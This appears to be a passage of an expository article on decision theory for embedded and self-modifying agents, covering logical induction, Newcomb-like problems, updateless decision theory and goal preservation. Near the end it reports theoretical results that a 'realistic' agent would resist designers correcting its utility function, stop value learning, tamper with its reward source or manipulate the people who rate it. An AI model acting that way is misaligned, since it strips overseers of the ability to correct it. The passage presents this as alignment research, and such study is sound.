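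In this theorem, the later self is the same program with more days to compute, whereas a rewritten successor may be a different program. An inductor can learn to trust another program's claims if the program produces them quickly and they are all theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. But this trust depends on a record of confirmed claims, which a newly written successor doesn't have.

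### Limits of the theorems

Almost all these results describe what happens eventually. If we replaced the prices on the first million days with arbitrary ones, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could make unlimited gains from a finite number of days. Even without this change, early beliefs can be badly inconsistent. On day 17, the inductor might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. The usual formula for the probability of A given B would then give 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 100%.

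No program can calculate how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. To find out whether S is provable, we could search for a proof while also checking whether the price is ever outside some margin after the day computed for it. If S is unprovable, its price converges to something below $1, so we would eventually see such a price. This method would therefore decide provability in PA, which no program can do.

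The construction is also far too slow to use. If the firm traded just ten sentences on some day, there would be about 10^20 ways to price them in whole cents, and the search may need much finer fractions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and doesn't usefully estimate how much computation such a reasoner needs for a particular task. A logical inductor also doesn't choose which questions to spend its time on.

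Accurate beliefs about its own code are not enough for an agent to decide how to act. As with the self-predicting agents, when an agent is almost sure it won't take an act, the value it assigns to that act depends on how it divides up a tiny probability, and the inductor's remaining errors can badly distort that value. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent does not cross because of a conditional it has validly proved. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should give sensible answers about impossible suppositions, but that it is unclear whether theirs does.

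### Following advice that keeps its promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea directly to choices. They begin with an agent that repeatedly faces two options. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. The second option would then be worth 1 if the agent knew it would choose the first, and 0 if it knew it would choose the second. Either way it should switch, so no deterministic agent can satisfy standard Bayesian theory on this problem.

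Their agent makes a choice in each round and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It consults a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
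- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. Its record, the sum of reward minus promise over the tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

In the problem with two options, one hypothesis recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is always correct, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates are therefore eventually at least 0.5, and its average reward must match them. Since the second option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent chooses it, the agent must choose the first in almost every round.

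Another hypothesis recommends the second option and predicts a reward of 1. The agent has to keep testing it, but each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1, and the tests can become rarer. Testing it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on takes only 20 tests in the first 524,288 rounds. The agent never has to work out what reward the second option would have given in a round when it chose the first.

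The same reasoning applies to a repeated five-and-ten problem. Taking the ten always yields the reward promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, so the agent learns to take the ten, whatever it can prove about acts it doesn't take. It also learns to bet sensibly on distant binary digits of π. If it can't predict the digits with its resources, it comes to prefer a sure 0.6 to a bet that pays the value of the digit, and the bet to a sure 0.4.

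Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion. Like logical induction, the criterion guarantees good results only in the long run and gives no guidance on how to bet on a single mathematical question. It also concerns only the reward in the present round, so an agent that meets it may take an option that gives a high reward now and ruins every later round. Testing hypotheses is risky for the same reason, since it may require an act that the agent can't undo.

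Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing a game repeatedly can converge to any pattern of play, including coordinated play, that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, this allows mutual cooperation even though each agent cares only about the current round. Suppose the agents are copies that always make the same move, and each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, with payoffs divided by 3 to fit the required range. Whenever they test a hypothesis that defecting earns 2.5, they get only 1, so both can keep rejecting it. But the criterion also allows agents to settle on mutual defection, if each one's tests of cooperation happen to occur when the other defects.

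## When an expected-utility agent would keep or change its own decision rule and goals

The agents in the previous sections choose by a fixed rule, such as the causal or the evidential formula. An agent that can rewrite its code could use its rule to calculate whether it would do better with a different one. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would prefer a different one. An agent with a reflectively consistent rule keeps that rule even when it is free to rewrite it.

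### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A transparent box A contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. The predictor put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take only B, and she has already left.

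An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It therefore takes only B. The predictor doesn't have to be this good, since any accuracy above 50.05% gives the same answer.

A causal agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in box B. If q is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. It therefore takes both, which the predictor usually foresees, leaving the agent with $1,000.

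### A rewrite that covers only the future

Suppose the causal agent hears about the game a day before being examined by the predictor. If it rewrites itself to take only box B, the rewrite will probably cause the predictor to fill the box. By the causal formula, the rewrite is worth $990,000 and the old code $11,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for the change. If the agent can rewrite itself only after the predictor has left, the rewrite is worth $1,000 less than the old code, so the agent keeps its old code.

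According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent would rewrite itself to choose whatever act was best by the causal calculation at the time of the rewrite. The new agent does well on predictions that the rewrite can influence, but it still takes both boxes if the predictor examined it before the rewrite. It also takes both boxes if the prediction is made later from a copy of the old code, because the rewrite has no effect on that copy.

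This gap leaves the agent open to blackmail. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has the agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. But his forecast comes from the old code, so the agent treats it as beyond its control. If the virus comes, refusing will cost $50 million more than paying, so the agent turns down the rewrite. The blackmailer predicts this from the code and releases the virus.

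Evidential agents are reflectively inconsistent too. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, each participant drinks one of two sodas, chosen at random. The chocolate soda creates an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and earns the participant $1,000,000. The vanilla soda creates a craving for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour of ice cream, 90% drank the matching soda.

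| When the evidential agent decides | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| After drinking the soda | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Before drinking the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

After the agent drinks the soda, choosing chocolate is evidence that it drank the favorable one. A binding commitment made before drinking provides no evidence of this, so the agent would commit to vanilla and later want to eat chocolate.

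### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory evaluates acts on a causal graph, as causal decision theory does, but the agent sets the node for the output of its decision computation instead of the node for its act. Arrows lead from this output node to the agent's act and to anything else that runs the same computation or accurately predicts it. When the agent considers taking one box, it sets the output node to "one box", which changes both its act and the predictor's forecast, so one-boxing is worth $990,000.

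In the smoking example, no arrow leads from the computation to the gene, so the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating the gene differently from a predictor by imagining a causal agent offered two binding commitments. The agent would gladly commit to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction, but it would refuse to commit to giving up smoking, because that would not improve its health.

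Their functional decision theory is a later version of the same idea, in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which don't affect each other but give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly.

In the forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky estimates that the theory handles 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. But drawing the arrows in its causal graphs requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which is still missing and which agents that choose by proof also need.

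### Acting on a commitment one never made

Timeless decision theory still lets the agent update on its observations before it chooses. Wei Dai removed this step in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and the approach became known as updateless decision theory. The agent has its own source code S and an input X, which contains all its memories and observations. It regards the world as a program that may run S in several places, and it may be unsure which program this is. For each possible output Y, it considers how each candidate program would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, calculated with its prior probabilities.

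The two theories disagree about counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov proposed. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it expects only to lose $10 by paying, so it refuses, while the updateless agent pays.

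When different possibilities don't affect each other in this way, the updateless agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. In Dai's example, an agent forecasts each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls. After one red ball, its best forecast for red is 4/9, just as conditioning would give, because the forecast it makes after drawing red affects its score only if it does draw red.

Under Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, an agent chooses its response to each observation separately. This can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions. It is told which press it is making but doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the other press will be green with probability g, its expected payoff is $10g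 for green and $5(1 − g) for red, so it presses red whenever g is below one third. Under Dai's revised rule, UDT 1.1, the agent compares whole policies and presses green both times.

### Whether a rewarded disposition makes the act rational

Defenders of causal decision theory accept that one-boxers end up richer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, it can be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer even though it is irrational to forgo the $1,000. Similarly, if someone offered a million dollars to anyone who could make themselves believe that the sky is green, it might be worth acquiring the belief even though it is false.

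Causal theorists can also object to the comparison of winnings. One-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers an empty one, so the two groups have different opportunities. Among people whose boxes have the same contents, those who take both always get $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this reply. He imagines a predictor who fills a box only for agents that choose by alphabetical order rather than by weighing consequences. A self-modifying agent would benefit from adopting the alphabetical rule before meeting this predictor, but this doesn't show that the rule is rational. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a decision rule only if the problem is fair, meaning that agents who make the same decision get the same payoff however they reach it. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take.

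The two sides then disagree about whether an agent may hold the prediction fixed while it compares its acts. Causal theorists think it must, since the prediction has already been made. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is like supposing that one calculator gives a new answer to a sum while another, doing the same sum, keeps the old answer. Reflective consistency alone can't settle the disagreement, because a causal theorist can agree that the agent should rewrite itself before the prediction is made and still deny that this affects what it should do in front of the boxes.

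The objection is harder to answer in counterfactual mugging. The one-boxer expects to leave with a million dollars, whereas the agent that hands over $10 knows it will get nothing in return, because it could have gained only in a case that did not happen. A defender of paying has to value the policy as a whole, and someone who cares only about what can still happen has no reason to do that.

### Why an updateless agent can approve of its own design

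An updateless agent already does what it would have committed to, so it seems to have no need to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this in *Understanding Trust*. They ask when an agent making one decision would keep the rule that governs its other decisions. Earlier work posed this tiling question for agents that rely on proof, while *Understanding Trust* poses it for agents that maximize expected utility.

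Every rewrite in their model has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might solder in a circuit that makes it stop at red lights, or it could pretend to solder and then stop at red lights anyway. The fairness assumption is that the two policies have the same expected utility because they produce the same outward behaviour. This assumption rules out problems like the alphabetical box.

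A UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it might do so when there is a tie. This follows almost immediately, because for any policy that includes rewrites, another policy can imitate it without them and do equally well. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses every act in advance, and the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made.

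For UDT 1.0, which makes its decisions separately, their main theorem uses these assumptions:

- A rewrite changes the agent's response to only one other observation, and it can't install a further rewrite.
- A rewrite is worth exactly as much as its imitation would be if the agent already gave the new response.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it may not know which acts the rule will choose.
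- The agent is certain that the response the rule chooses is also part of the best combination of that response and a harmless act now.
- The agent values "whatever response belongs to the best combination" at least as highly as the best specific response it can name.

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself tonight so that it will leave the building if an alarm sounds tomorrow, and the rewrite is worth 8. Fairness implies that pretending to make the rewrite is also worth 8, given that the agent would leave anyway. The best combination of a harmless act tonight and a response tomorrow is therefore worth at least 8. The agent may not know what this response is, but it is certain that its rule will choose it. The last assumption then implies that the agent can expect at least 8 from its best harmless act tonight, with tomorrow's decision left to the rule, so it gains nothing extra from the rewrite.

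The argument requires both decisions to use the same prior and the same utility function. Suppose the later decision is between a safe act worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The earlier agent gives success a probability of 0.4, but the later one gives it 0.7 and will take the risk. By the earlier agent's beliefs, forcing the safe act would raise expected utility by 0.1, so it prefers to rewrite its code to do so, even though both agents follow the same rule. An agent that updates can disagree with its later self like this, as happens when the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging. UDT avoids the disagreement by using the original prior every time.

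Demski and colleagues hope that such theorems will eventually help explain when people can trust AI systems. This theorem doesn't cover that case, because people and machines don't start with the same prior.

The last assumption in the list is also strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent also has to calculate expectations about its own expectations, which would need something like Christiano's scheme for probabilities about probabilities.

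Keeping the original prior is a problem if that prior is bad, as a logical inductor's early beliefs can be. An updateless agent can still learn from ordinary evidence when doing so raises its expected utility. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same flips, the agent should pay when its estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get similar behaviour from an agent that learns by thinking longer.

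### Judging the future by present or future goals

So far the agent has kept its goals and changed only how it pursues them. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will normally protect its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future versions share them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it calculates value.

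In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or the policy that the agent will use from the next step on. Let h′ be the history after an action and the percept that follows it, and let γ be the discount factor. The value of an action can then take three forms:

Hedonistic: E[u_next(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy)]

Ignorant: E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy)]

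Realistic: E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, next policy)]

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent judges every step by its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, even if it changes its code. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that the modified policy will choose those actions.

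Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.5 per step by the original utility function. After the change, the agent would no longer care how it played and would earn 0.1 per step by the original function. It can still make a good move in the current step while making the change.

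| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

Under the original utility function, the change is worth 1.4, with 0.5 now and 0.9 from all later steps combined. The hedonistic agent makes the change because its new utility function will give every future position the maximum score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between making the change and not making it, and might damage itself by accident.

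Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that choose to self-modify when doing so is exactly as good as not doing so.

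The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It also implies that the agent will keep its original goal even if that goal is a mistake. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If it is supposed to learn its values over time, it may prefer to stop learning and keep the ones it has. It may also remove any code that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. An agent whose goal is to receive high rewards could also tamper with the chess program that sends them, since the theorem does not rule this out.

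### When the environment can reach the code

Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's percepts don't depend on how it has modified itself. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption, because the predictor decides what to put in the box by examining the agent. So a causal agent that wants money can have good reason to change its policy without changing its goal.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied self-modifying agents without this protection. In their 2011 and 2012 models, the environment can read the agent's code or overwrite it. An environment that reads the code can respond to what the agent would do, as Newcomb's predictor does. If it can also overwrite the code, the agent can't assume that its present program will choose its next action, even if the agent decides not to modify it.

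In Wyeth and Hutter's most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. That machine does all the agent's computation and may change or erase the bits at any time. They accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Without further assumptions about the environment, for example, nothing guarantees that the agent will keep running long enough to learn anything.

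Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, starts from the practical difficulty that an agent can't evaluate an upgrade by simulating its more capable self. Hibbard's agent learns the effect of upgrades from its record instead. For each past step i, it adds up the discounted utility it has received since then, up to the present step t, and scales the total:

value(i) = [u(i) + γ · u(i+1) + … + γ^(t−i) · u(t)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

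With γ = 0.5 and utilities of 0.3 and 0.6 over two steps, the value is (0.3 + 0.3)/0.75 = 0.8. The division makes short and long records comparable. The agent then finds the program that best explains its observations together with these values, preferring short programs. It uses this program to predict the value of each possible next action and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

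The agent doesn't plan beyond the next action, so it needs no assumption about what kind of agent it will be later. If more computing power has led to higher values in the past, the agent can predict that another upgrade will too. Hibbard compares this to the relationship between a chess program's search depth and its rating, which lets people estimate how strong an improved program will be before anyone builds it. The agent can also learn from upgrades it has seen other agents make, but it has little basis for predicting the results of a rewrite unlike anything in its record.

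If people supply the utilities, the agent might raise them by changing the people. Hibbard therefore proposes a rule that compares how people would rate the same events before and after an action. In the strictest version, an action gets a value of zero if it raises those ratings at all, for example from 0.5 to 0.8, so the agent learns to avoid such actions. The rule would also penalize teaching someone to enjoy music, since the pupil would come to rate the same concert more highly. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the learned model will prevent every future manipulation, and suggests estimating the probability that it will.
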